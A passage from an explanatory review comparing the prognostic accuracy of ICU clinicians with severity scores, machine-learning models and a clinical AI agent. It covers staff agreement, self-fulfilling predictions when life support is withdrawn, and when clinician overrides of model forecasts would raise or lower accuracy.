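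Confidence explained 9% of the variation in accuracy for survival in that study and 18% for function. These results are closer to the Philadelphia result than they appear. Squaring the correlation between confidence and accuracy gives about 8% for the Philadelphia doctors' forecasts of six-month survival, though the match is rough because the figure was calculated differently in the two studies. A sign that explains 8% of the variation can still separate forecasts that are right 93% of the time from forecasts that are right 68% of the time. The cardiac arrest study is better evidence that clinicians' confidence is too high in general than that it carries no information. Its clinicians also worked from written descriptions, without seeing the patient.

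### Unanimous forecasts in Chicago

Agreement is easier to check than confidence because clinicians don't have to rate how sure they are. PulmCCM's *It's official -- Someone's being too negative* describes a study by Meadow and colleagues (2011) of 560 consecutive patients in a medical ICU at the University of Chicago. Each day, the researchers privately asked each patient's attending physician, fellow, resident and nurse whether the patient would survive to leave hospital. They collected more than 6,000 answers over more than 2,000 patient-days.

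Of the 433 patients who survived, 99 (23%) had at least one forecast of death, but only 15 (3%) had a day on which all the staff forecast death.

| Forecasts of death | Patients who died before discharge |
|---|---|
| Some staff forecast death, others survival | 52–66%, depending on the number of dissenters |
| All staff forecast death on one day | 84% |
| All staff forecast death on three or more days | 88% |

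Forecasts of death were much more accurate when they were unanimous, but repeating a unanimous forecast added little accuracy. One reason is that the same people were assessing the same patient and had probably not changed their minds. Another is selection, since patients who died soon after the first unanimous forecast never received a third, and those who did may have been slightly tougher than the rest.

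Dufour and colleagues also found that doctors' forecasts improved little with time. A week after their first estimates, doctors gave new ones for 70 of the patients. The new estimates had an AUC of 0.73 for survival to three months, compared with 0.69 for the first, a difference that chance could explain. The average estimate moved by less than five percentage points, and individual doctors' changes did not bring their forecasts closer to the outcome. The study was small and could have missed a modest improvement. Some doctors were also no longer treating the patient by the second week and had to rely on the records.

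Forecasting in Chicago was hardest for the patients who stayed longest. By the third day, more than three-quarters of the survivors had left the unit, and about half of the patients who would die had died. PulmCCM reports that 50% of those who remained eventually died, though its approximate patient counts suggest nearer 40%. The death rate among remaining patients stayed about the same through at least the tenth day. Staff disagreed about 75% of the patients who stayed more than three days. They were therefore least likely to agree about the patients whose outcomes were most uncertain, for whom a reviewer would most want help.

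Staff also sometimes agreed that a patient would survive and were wrong. Of the 127 patients who died, 35 had at least one day on which everyone expected them to live. A patient can get much worse after such a day, so the staff may not have misread the evidence they had.

In his reply to PulmCCM, Meadow said that requiring unanimity or several days of consistent forecasts makes a forecast of death more trustworthy but misses more of the deaths. The AUC does not seem to rise, which suggests that waiting for everyone to agree works like raising the cutoff on a score from 50% to 80% and does not make staff any better at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive. Fewer but more reliable forecasts may be enough for a reviewer deciding when to override, since she needs to be right only when she overrides.

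When the staff disagreed, attending physicians were more likely to predict survival and nurses to predict death. About half of these patients lived, so neither group was clearly more accurate. Deferring to the attending because of rank, or to the nurse because of time at the bedside, would have changed which errors the unit made but not greatly reduced their number.

Some failed forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. In 2014 Meadow's group reported on 350 patients who had spent at least 72 hours in the unit. Of the 187 with any forecast of death before discharge, 104 (56%) died in hospital. But of the 120 with a corroborated forecast, 112 (93%) died within six months. The other eight survived longer, so even a corroborated forecast is not certain. A doctor who overrides a score for the risk of death in hospital may be wrong about that outcome but right about the patient's prospects, so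 the reviewer and the algorithm need to forecast the same event over the same period.

### How much a second opinion adds

If two people formed their forecasts from separate evidence, their likelihood ratios would multiply. In Philadelphia, a confident doctor's forecast of death within six months had a ratio of 33, and a confident nurse's had a ratio of 9.9. Separate evidence would have given a combined ratio of about 327, but the actual ratio when both were confident and agreed was 40. The nurse's agreement therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.2 instead of 9.9. Requiring agreement also reduced the number of usable cases from 120 to 66. Agreement added more to forecasts of whether the patient would return home, where separate evidence would have given a ratio of 19 and the actual ratio was 15. All these estimates rest on few patients. The ratio of 40, for example, comes from 15 forecasts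 of death, of which 14 were right.

The Dutch study of students, nurses and doctors allows the same check with three people. Cox and colleagues found that each additional prediction of death multiplied the odds of death by 2.4, so the odds were about 14 times higher when all three predicted death than when none did. A doctor's prediction alone multiplied the odds by 7.7, so agreement from the other two less than doubled that figure. If the three groups had relied on separate evidence, their odds ratios would multiply to about 210.

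The overlap arises partly because staff may repeat in private what they have heard from a colleague. The Chicago researchers questioned staff separately, but those staff still did ward rounds together. Even people who never talk to each other will share some errors, because they see the same monitors and the same patient. In the Dutch unit, where staff answered within three hours of admission, doctors and nurses still gave the same forecast for 90% of patients. Most of those forecasts were of survival, and because both groups rarely forecast death, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 73% of patients.

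Discussion among staff has benefits that a forecast cannot show, such as letting a nurse tell the doctor that a patient has stopped responding to his family, but a joint estimate can still be wrong. In *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty*, staff from several professions agreed on estimates of how long frail hospital patients would live. Accuracy ranged from 76% for estimates of under a month to 50% for estimates of one to three months.

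### Confident cases may be easy cases

High accuracy in confident cases does not by itself justify an override, because the model may also be accurate in those cases. The Philadelphia doctors were right about 111 of the 120 patients for whom they confidently forecast survival or death at six months. If a model had also been right about 111, doctors who overrode it at every disagreement would have been right half the time, a precision of 50%, and would not have improved accuracy. If the model had been right about 99 and the doctors had disagreed with it on 20 patients, they would have been right about 16 of those 20, a precision of 80%.

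The cases in which doctors were confident seem to have been easier. A third of those patients died within six months, compared with half of the rest, so forecasting survival for everyone would have been right more often in the confident group. The doctors were also less confident about patients with high APACHE III scores. But likelihood ratios for forecasts of six-month survival were similar across all four quarters of the APACHE III range, so the doctors' skill did not depend on patients being only mildly ill.

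The forecasts contained information that the clinical data lacked. Detsky and colleagues built models from clinical variables, including APACHE III scores and other illnesses, and found that adding the doctors' and nurses' forecasts and confidence ratings significantly improved the AUC for death in hospital, death within six months and return home. But the clinical variables dated from around admission, whereas the staff gave their forecasts on days three to six. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from what happened in between, which an updated score could have included. The researchers also added the forecasts and confidence ratings at the same time, so the improvement does not show how much the confidence ratings contributed.

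## When a prediction of death leads to death

The Philadelphia doctors who forecast their patients' deaths also helped decide how long to continue treatment. Suppose the man with pneumonia is on a ventilator and his doctor becomes convinced that he will die. She tells his wife, they agree to stop the ventilator, and he dies that evening. Researchers who check her forecast will count it as correct, even if he would have recovered with another week of treatment. A self-fulfilling prediction is one that comes true because it changes treatment.

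When a doctor wrongly expects a patient to die and stops treatment, the patient dies and she never learns of her mistake, as she would have if she had wrongly expected the patient to live. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, point out that such deaths seem to confirm doctors' pessimism, so experience can make their judgment worse. These deaths also raise doctors' measured accuracy, which may partly explain why doctors were more accurate than severity scores in the early studies.

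### How a useless forecast can look accurate

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of death with full treatment, and a doctor forecasts death for 200 of them at random. If nobody acts on her forecasts, 60 of the 200 die, the same 30% as among the other 800. If the team instead withdraws life support from half of the 200, all 100 of those patients die, as do 30 of the remaining 100. As a result, 130 of her 200 forecasts count as correct.

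| Share of death forecasts the team acts on | Death forecasts that come true | Deaths among all 1,000 patients | AUC of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 300 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 48% | 335 | 0.56 |
| Half | 65% | 370 | 0.62 |
| Three-quarters | 83% | 405 | 0.67 |
| All | 100% | 440 | 0.73 |

When the team acts on half of the forecasts, the doctor's AUC is 0.62, the same as the nurses' in the Dutch study. Nobody could tell from the AUC alone whether the nurses were guessing.

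Withdrawing life support because of a forecast of death can also make bad overrides look good. Suppose a score correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of death and so forecasts survival for all of them. A doctor then picks 200 of these patients at random and forecasts death instead. If everyone gets full treatment, the doctor's forecasts of death have a precision of 30%, and the overrides lower accuracy from 70% to 62%. If the team withdraws support from half of the 200 and those patients die, the precision is 65%, and the overrides appear to raise accuracy from 63% to 69%. In general, if p is the risk of death with full treatment and w is the share of death forecasts that lead the team to withdraw support, random forecasts of death have a measured precision of w + (1 − w)p. With p at 30%, the precision passes 50% once the team withdraws support in about 29% of these cases.

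Overrides in the other direction are easier to check. If the score predicts death and the doctor disagrees, treatment usually continues and the outcome shows whether the doctor was right. A hospital that ranked its doctors by override precision could therefore reward pessimism.

### Estimates below 10%

In *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, Graeme Rocker and colleagues studied the consequences of doctors' forecasts for 851 adults on ventilators at 15 hospitals, all with an expected ICU stay of at least three days. Each day they recorded the patient's organ failure, treatment and wishes about life support, and asked the doctor and the bedside nurse to estimate the patient's chance of surviving intensive care. Doctors put that chance below 10% at least once for 341 patients. Only 304 patients (36% of the total) died in the ICU, so at least 37 of the 341 survived it.

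The researchers then calculated hazard ratios, which compare death rates between patients who are similar in all but one respect. Each extra five points on an organ failure score multiplied the rate of death by 2.5, and needing drugs to support the circulation multiplied it by 2.1. After the researchers adjusted for these and other factors, a doctor's estimate of survival below 10% still predicted death, and did so more strongly than severity of illness, organ failure or the use of those drugs. A nurse's estimate below 10% did not independently predict death. Staff were more likely to withdraw ventilation, circulatory drugs and dialysis after a doctor's low estimate.

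In other studies nurses ranked patients about as well as doctors or slightly worse, so a difference in skill probably does not fully explain the contrast. Doctors have more influence over whether treatment continues, which suggests that their estimates predicted death partly because they changed treatment. The contrast is not conclusive, though, because doctors and nurses often agree, and a statistical model that includes both estimates measures only what the nurse's estimate adds to the doctor's.

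A doctor's low estimate of survival was more strongly linked to death in patients with less organ failure. This could happen if withdrawing treatment caused some of the deaths, because these patients had more chance of surviving with continued treatment. It could also happen if doctors knew things the organ failure score missed, which would matter most when the score looked reassuring.

### Brain haemorrhage and lung disease

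Studies of brain haemorrhage provide more direct evidence because they compare forecasts with outcomes when treatment continues. Becker and colleagues concluded in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (2001) that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome. Some patients in categories with a traditionally poor outlook recovered reasonably well with aggressive treatment.

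Morgenstern and colleagues (2015) compared a severity score's predictions with the outcomes of 109 patients at five hospitals who had reduced consciousness and received full medical care for at least five days. The score predicted that about 50% would die within 30 days, but only 20% did. Patients with higher scores were still more likely to die, so the score could rank patients by risk to some extent, even though its probabilities were much too high. The University of Maryland School of Medicine summarises the study in *Prognostication in intracerebral hemorrhage*.

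Limits on care may not explain the whole 30-point gap. The 109 patients came from a group of 417, of whom 148 had do-not-resuscitate orders before the fifth day. Doctors probably wrote these orders for many of the sickest patients, and the five-day requirement may also have excluded people who died sooner. The remaining patients could therefore have had a better outlook than their scores suggested, even if early limits on care had caused no deaths.

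Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival improved markedly after one English hospital introduced a standard set of early treatments. They attributed the improvement to fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours. Such an order should rule out only resuscitation, but staff may also reduce other treatment. *Mechanical Ventilation for Comatose Patients with Inoperative Acute Intracerebral Hemorrhage* cites a report that patients with these orders did not have poor outcomes when they otherwise received proper care.

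Doctors can also be too pessimistic about patients with severe lung disease. Wildman, Sanderson and colleagues (2007) asked admitting doctors at 92 British ICUs and three high dependency units to predict survival for 832 patients with COPD, asthma or both (*Implications of prognostic pessimism in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*).

| Patients | Forecast survival at 180 days | Actual survival |
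|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 62% |
| The fifth with the worst forecasts | 10% | 40% |
| The tenth with the worst forecasts | about 3% | about 36% |

Among the roughly 166 patients in the worst fifth, doctors expected about 17 to survive, and about 66 did. The error was visible only because these patients had been admitted. Wildman and colleagues suspect that doctors were even more pessimistic about the patients they turned away, but nobody could observe how those patients would have fared in intensive care. The researchers suggest that scarcity may encourage such pessimism, because refusing someone a bed is easier for a doctor who believes treatment would be futile. When kidney dialysis was scarce, doctors often made similar predictions about patients who did not receive it.

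### What models learn from these records

A model can learn doctors' pessimism from patients' outcomes, even if it never receives a doctor's forecast. Many patients remain in a coma after cardiac arrest, and most deaths follow a decision to limit treatment. If developers label everyone who dies this way as unable to recover, the model largely learns when doctors limited treatment in the past, as Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*.

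Elmer and colleagues tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, 1,431 died after withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each case, and each independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

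In 64% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. This threshold is low, so the figure does not mean that 64% of the patients would have recovered. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in only 14% of cases, and all the experts reviewing a case did so in 18 cases. Even so, the estimates may have been too low, because the experts knew that the patients had died and had learned from past outcomes that withdrawal of life support had affected.

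Shen and colleagues used these expert estimates to test models of recovery. Two versions of a neural network had almost the same AUC, 0.882 and 0.884, for patients whose outcomes were known. For patients whose treatment had been limited, one version's probabilities differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by 5. The version closer to the experts did much worse on patients with known outcomes, with a Brier score of 0.407 compared with 0.116 for the other version (lower is better). Giving all those patients their group's average chance of recovery would have scored 0.22. A good AUC among patients with known outcomes therefore doesn't show that a model's probabilities are right for patients whose doctors are considering withdrawing treatment.

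A model can also pick up doctors' judgment from its inputs. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis orders certain tests, and the model can use the order as a sign of her suspicion. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, describe an early Epic sepsis model whose AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning, the AUC fell to 0.47. The AUC of an updated version fell by only about 0.02 in a similar test, so the problem varies between models. If a model depends on the doctor's actions, a prediction that matches her judgment is not independent evidence that she is right.

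### How a harmful model can become more accurate

Once a hospital uses a model to choose treatments, the model's accuracy no longer shows whether it is safe. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* with an invented hospital that treats end-stage cancer. To limit side effects, the hospital gives radiotherapy only to patients who a model predicts will live at least six months. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

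Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone has radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. A forecast that the first group will survive and the second will die is right for 60% of survivors and 60% of deaths, which gives an AUC of 0.60. If the second group doesn't have radiotherapy, only 20 of them survive for six months. The forecast is then right for 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths, so the AUC rises to 0.71, even though 20 more patients have died.

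Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that divides patients by one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that if the hospital now treats only patients with a good forecast, and the treatment harms neither group, the model's AUC cannot fall. When a hospital stops giving a helpful treatment to the group with the worse outlook, the gap between the groups' outcomes widens and the model ranks patients better. This happens regardless of how accurate the model was at first. Interpreting a change in AUC therefore requires knowing whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

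| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Only patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Only patients with a bad forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Only patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |

An alarm that prompts extra treatment for high-risk patients can look less accurate because the treatment saves some of them. A hospital that judged the alarm by its AUC might therefore switch it off.

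Checking calibration can reveal a change that cannot be seen in the AUC. In the radiotherapy example, the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated before and after its introduction cannot have changed either group's survival. But poor calibration afterwards could result from benefit as well as harm. They recommend randomised trials that give only some caregivers access to the model and compare patients' outcomes. The SUPPORT trial had a similar design.

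The proof covers a much simpler setting than an ICU, where treatment already varies between patients and models use many features, so the table cannot replace a trial. Still, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models in simulations whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

### When the patient would have died anyway

Withdrawing treatment does not make a correct forecast wrong. If the man with pneumonia would have died in hospital on Friday even with full treatment, but dies on Tuesday because the ventilator is stopped, his doctor was still right to forecast a hospital death. *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death* (2018) questions even the assumption that invasive treatment always prolongs dying patients' lives.

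Many decisions also follow the patient's own wishes. In the study by Rocker and colleagues, a patient's preference to limit life support raised the rate of death about tenfold, far more than five extra points of organ failure did. Elmer and colleagues accept that families can reasonably stop treatment even when recovery is possible, for example because they doubt the quality of that recovery would be acceptable. A death that follows such a decision is still no evidence of what would have happened with full treatment.

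In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) found evidence that withdrawal often followed a correct forecast of a poor outcome. They compared 39 German patients whose doctors withdrew treatment within four weeks with 101 whose treatment continued for at least that long. All were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest, and the groups were similar at the start of the study. Within two weeks, tests showed no brain response to nerve stimulation in 48% of the withdrawal group, 7% of the patients who did badly despite continued treatment, and none of those who recovered well.

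Goetze and colleagues also fitted a model to the patients whose treatment had continued. Among the patients whose treatment was withdrawn, 30 had complete data, and the model gave 27 of them at least a 90% probability of a poor outcome. This supports the view that most had little chance of recovery, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot validate the forecasts, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared if treatment had continued.

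Predictions of death are also often wrong. In the Chicago study, *Power and limitations of daily prognostications of death*, only 107 of the 206 patients with at least one such prediction died in hospital. A single pessimistic opinion did not usually determine whether a patient died, although one shared by the whole team might have had more influence.

### Separating the forecast from its effects

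Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting forecasts from people who do not influence treatment. The Dutch students took no part in their patients' care, so their forecasts were unlikely to cause deaths. But even if a student's forecast is kept secret, a doctor may also expect the patient to die and withdraw treatment, and the student's forecast then counts as correct.

Some trials delay the forecast and have an external doctor make it. The protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* requires a wait of at least 72 hours before anyone forecasts recovery after cardiac arrest. The external doctor does not know which trial treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawing life support. This keeps opinions about the trial treatment from affecting the forecast, but the forecast could still affect care if the treating team learns of it.

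Waiting may change when treatment stops more than how often it stops. In *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest*, Lagebrant examined 1,829 patients from an earlier trial. Doctors withdrew treatment from about 36% of patients in both groups, those with a forecast made under the trial's rules and those without. The median time to withdrawal was 141 hours with such a forecast and 53 hours without one. The trial did not randomly assign patients to these groups, so the difference may partly reflect how ill they were.

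*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out groups, in which some patients do not receive the treatment a model recommends so that researchers can see what happens without it. Such a group would be hard to justify if the treatment was likely to save lives. But if a model's forecast might lead clinicians to withdraw treatment, the hold-out patients would continue to receive it, which is easier to defend if it matches their wishes.

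Researchers can also study places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. Goetze and colleagues cite a South Korean registry and an Italian study. In both, every recommended pair of warning signs after cardiac arrest identified poor outcomes without a false alarm. Withdrawal can't easily explain these results, but Elmer and colleagues note that doctors in such places may still treat patients less intensively when they expect them to die.

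Studies can also include only patients who received full treatment. Among the German patients whose treatment continued, none of the 16 with at least two bad signs within 14 days recovered well. Of the 15 with at least two bad signs within seven days, one did. Using the first test results instead of the latest raised the false-alarm rate for absent eye reflexes from 3% to 18%, so withdrawing treatment early is especially risky. Even the 14-day result leaves some doubt. Only 33 patients in the study recovered well, so a true false-alarm rate of about 10% could still produce no false alarms by chance.

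Leaving out patients whose treatment stopped early also removes many of the sickest. Researchers can include everyone and calculate how much the unknown outcomes could change the result. In the study by Elmer and colleagues, 26% of patients had a good outcome, but the figure would rise to 86% if every patient with an unknown outcome could have recovered. The experts' estimates suggest that the true figure is much closer to 26%, provided that past withdrawals have not made the experts too pessimistic as well.

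## Machine-learning models and AI agents compared with ICU clinicians

Machine-learning models usually rank patients by risk better than severity scores do, so doctors have less room to improve on the models' estimates by overriding them. How much room remains depends on how the models compare with doctors on the same patients.

### Forecasting kidney injury in Leuven

One of the earlier direct comparisons was about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up as a rise in creatinine (a waste product in the blood) or a fall in urine output. A forecast of kidney injury is much less likely to be self-fulfilling than a forecast of death.

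Flechet, Falini and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning versus physicians’ prediction of acute kidney injury*, tested a set of models called the AKIpredictor in five ICUs at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The models estimate the risk of moderate or severe kidney injury in the first week of intensive care. At admission, their inputs include blood glucose and whether doctors suspect sepsis. The next morning they add creatinine, the APACHE II score and other results, and after 24 hours they add trends in urine output and blood pressure. Doctors estimated the same risk as a percentage at about the same three times, without seeing the models' estimates. Of the 252 patients, 30 (12%) developed moderate or severe kidney injury.

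| Time of forecast | Patients with a doctor's forecast | Doctors' AUC | AKIpredictor's AUC, same patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 120 of 252 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First morning | 187 of 238 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| After 24 hours | 89 of 195 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

The doctors ranked patients slightly better each time, but chance could explain each difference. They also had a little more time. On average, they answered 68 minutes after admission and 140 minutes after the morning time point, so they may have seen results that the models lacked.

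Flechet and colleagues report that more than half the patients had no doctor's forecast at admission. Research staff handed out the questionnaires only in office hours, which favoured planned admissions over emergencies. Nothing suggests that doctors declined to rate the hardest cases, but the rated patients may still have been easier to forecast, since the AKIpredictor's AUC after 24 hours was 0.89 for them and 0.85 for all patients. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about emergency patients who arrive at night, when a junior doctor might most want a model's help.

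The doctors overestimated the risk. On the first morning, their yes-or-no answers forecast kidney injury for 35 of the 187 patients, and only 11 of the 35 developed it. They missed two other cases. (These counts follow from the published percentages.)

### Net benefit

Overestimating risk does little harm if the response to an alarm is cheap and safe, but it matters a great deal if the response is a toxic drug. Net benefit takes this into account. It counts every patient above a chosen risk threshold as an alarm, then subtracts the false alarms from the true ones after giving each false alarm a weight that depends on the threshold. For n patients and a threshold t,

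net benefit = (true alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) × t/(1 − t).

The weight is 1/9 at a threshold of 10%, the same exchange rate as in the ovarian surgery example, and 1 at a threshold of 50%.

Of the doctors' 35 forecasts of kidney injury, 11 were right and 24 were false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, where nine false alarms offset one true alarm, their net benefit was 11 − 24/9, or about 8.3 true alarms (0.045 per patient). At 50%, where one false alarm offsets one true alarm, it was 11 − 24 = −13, so raising no alarms would have been better. Net benefit is zero at a threshold of 31%, which equals the share of alarms that were right (11/35).

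A forecaster also has to do better than raising an alarm for everyone, which can be the best policy when the threshold is very low. Flechet and colleagues calculated net benefit at each threshold from the doctors' and models' percentage estimates. The table shows the thresholds at which the forecasts did better than both alarms for everyone and alarms for no one.

| Time of forecast | Doctors | AKIpredictor |
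|---|---|---|
| Admission | 0–26% | 0–74% |
| First morning | 0–10% and 90–96% | 0–48% |
| After 24 hours | Most of 0–67%, and 80–100% | 0–50% |

On the first morning, the doctors' predictions had an AUC of 0.94, but their percentages were not useful for decisions at risk thresholds between 10% and 90%. The doctors could tell which patients were at greater risk, but they overestimated the risk itself. Current prevention mainly involves maintaining blood pressure and avoiding drugs that damage the kidneys. These measures call for a low threshold, so the doctors' forecasts were good enough to guide them. A trial of a risky new treatment would need a higher threshold, where the AKIpredictor was more useful. The exact threshold ranges are uncertain because only 13 of the rated patients developed kidney injury after the first morning.

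A formula that combined the doctors' forecasts with the AKIpredictor's did not rank patients by risk better than the doctors alone, but it was better calibrated and useful over a wider range. Recalibrating the doctors' percentages without the model might have produced much of this improvement. Doctors in Leuven would have had little reason to replace the model's percentages with their own, even though they ranked patients at least as well as the model did.

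### Models trained on tens of thousands of patients

More recent comparisons have favoured the models. In *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues compared how well ICU clinicians and published models forecast imminent failure of the circulation or breathing. They report "notable gains relative to clinicians" and suggest that the models could complement clinicians' judgment. They call these results early, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

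*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes two models of this kind from the University Hospital of Bern. Their developers trained them on data from more than 55,000 patients admitted between 2008 and 2019. The model for respiratory failure turns 18 clinical variables into over 300 features that describe how each variable changes over time. A computer can recalculate these features for every patient on the unit around the clock, which no doctor can do. The models' advantage over doctors may therefore be larger when predicting organ failure in the next few hours than when predicting survival over several months, where a patient's age and illnesses matter more than the latest readings.

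López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, also found that a model was more accurate than ICU clinicians, in this case on a subset of cases. They trained it on records of 27,062 patients, including vital signs, blood results, operations, medical devices and ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It forecasts 33 outcomes, with an AUC of 0.86 for death in hospital and 0.90 for death within a day. When the clinicians saw the model's output, their own forecasts improved on average.

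The clinicians could not examine the patients because these cases came from past records. The doctors in Leuven were caring for the patients they assessed, and they ranked them by risk at least as well as the AKIpredictor did. The models and outcomes differ too much to show that bedside contact explains the different results. But a comparison based on records excludes what a doctor learns at the bedside that the model lacks, which is her best reason to override it.

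### An AI agent and three clinicians forecast the same deaths

Unlike these models, an AI agent chooses which information to collect. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Decision2Care on patients with eight conditions, including brain haemorrhage, sepsis and pneumonia. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to every available action, such as retrieving a scan report or a blood result, and carries out the most probable one. When it stops, it estimates the probabilities of four outcomes: death within 7 days, on days 8 to 30, or on days 31 to 90, and survival beyond day 90.

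For example, the agent estimated that a woman of about 61 with a brain haemorrhage had a 55% risk of death within 30 days, based only on her diagnosis. It raised the estimate to 79% after reading her scan report, which described several areas of bleeding and pressure on the brain, and she died. The agent first estimated a 60% risk for a man of about 52 with the same diagnosis. It lowered this to 8% after retrieving notes showing that he was awake and following commands, and he survived.

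The agent used records from the first eight hours after arrival in the emergency department. Its AUC was 0.87 for death within 30 days and 0.85 for death within 90 days, each measured on about 8,600 cases from one Boston hospital. Bao and colleagues also compared it with three severity scores in intensive care. For patients with brain haemorrhage, its AUC after 12 hours was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the best of the three scores after 24 hours. It had a similar lead for brain injury, but no clear lead in the other six conditions.

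Three ICU clinicians then forecast outcomes for 72 of the emergency patients. Two were qualified anaesthesiologists and one was a resident, and each had worked exclusively in intensive care for 1.5 to 2.5 years. All three co-authored the study, but they made their forecasts without knowing the outcomes or the agent's predictions. They received every record available to the agent, a median of 124 per patient. The agent had retrieved a median of 54% of each patient's records, including 93% of those the clinicians marked as essential.

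| Forecaster | AUC, 30 days | AUC, 90 days | AUC, 30 days, reweighted | AUC, 90 days, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 0.720 | 0.655 | 0.927 | 0.867 |
| Clinician 2 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 0.933 | 0.888 |
| Clinician 3 | 0.670 | 0.637 | 0.875 | 0.822 |
| Average of the three clinicians' forecasts | 0.727 | 0.696 | 0.923 | 0.883 |
| Agent | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.844 |

All the figures in the first two columns are low because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose many patients for whom the agent had been wrong. Its 90-day forecasts were wrong for 33 of the 72 sampled patients (46%), compared with 26% of all cases. The reweighted columns correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of case that were underrepresented in the sample. These figures are imprecise because the weighting reduces the effective sample size from 72 patients to about 15.

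The agent and the clinicians performed similarly on both measures. Only one of the six comparisons with an individual clinician showed a significant difference, in favour of clinician 2 at 90 days. Patients were selected for the agent's errors, which put it at a disadvantage, so that difference may not hold in ordinary cases. Clinician 3 felt unsure about only 15 of the 90-day forecasts, far fewer than the other two clinicians, yet had the lowest AUC.

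### What a majority override could repair and damage

If a hospital had let the three clinicians override the agent whenever at least two of them disagreed with its yes-or-no forecast of death within 90 days, they could have corrected at most 13 of its 33 errors (39%). In the other 20, at least two clinicians were also wrong, including 10 in which all three were wrong.

The majority could also have reversed some of the agent's 39 correct forecasts. Bao and colleagues do not report how many, but their other figures set an upper limit. Based on their sensitivities and specificities, the clinicians made 80 wrong forecasts in total. At least 50 of these were for the 33 patients the agent got wrong, with 30 in the ten cases that all three clinicians got wrong and 20 in the ten that exactly two got wrong. That leaves at most 30 wrong forecasts for the other 39 patients. A wrong majority requires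 at least two wrong forecasts for the same patient, so the majority could have reversed between 0 and 15 correct forecasts.

The last column of the table gives the estimated accuracy in an ordinary group of patients, where the agent is wrong 26% of the time. The estimate assumes that the majority would correct the same share of wrong forecasts, and wrongly overturn the same share of correct ones, as in the sample.

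| Correct forecasts damaged | Override precision, 72 cases | Accuracy, 72 cases | Accuracy, ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overriding | – | 54% | 74% |
| 0 of 39 | 100% | 72% | 84% |
| 5 of 39 | 72% | 65% | 75% |
| 10 of 39 | 57% | 58% | 65% |
| 15 of 39 | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Overriding would raise accuracy in the sample if it made fewer than 13 correct forecasts wrong. In an ordinary group, it would raise accuracy only if it made five or fewer of the sample's correct forecasts wrong. Adding extra errors to a test set gives reviewers more wrong forecasts to fix and fewer correct ones to spoil, so the test makes overriding look better than it would be in practice.

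If the clinicians' errors on these 39 patients were independent, the majority would have been wrong about roughly two to six of them. In ordinary cases, the effect of the overrides would then have ranged from a useful gain to a slight loss. If the clinicians tended to be wrong about the same patients, the result would be worse. The forecasts would also take about ten minutes of clinicians' time per patient, at a median of 3.4 minutes each.

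A simpler correction, changing the threshold at which the agent predicts death, might achieve as much without a clinician. The agent ranked patients well, but forecasting survival for everyone would have been wrong less often, because only 24% of the patients in the full set of cases died within 90 days. The agent's main weakness may therefore be its threshold, though Bao and colleagues have not yet tested the calibration of its mortality forecasts.

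### Why the agent and the clinicians were wrong about the same patients

The clinicians were at least about twice as likely to be wrong about patients the agent got wrong as about those it got right. They were wrong in 51% to 64% of their forecasts for the first group and 15% to 26% for the second. These are ranges because of the same gap in the published figures.

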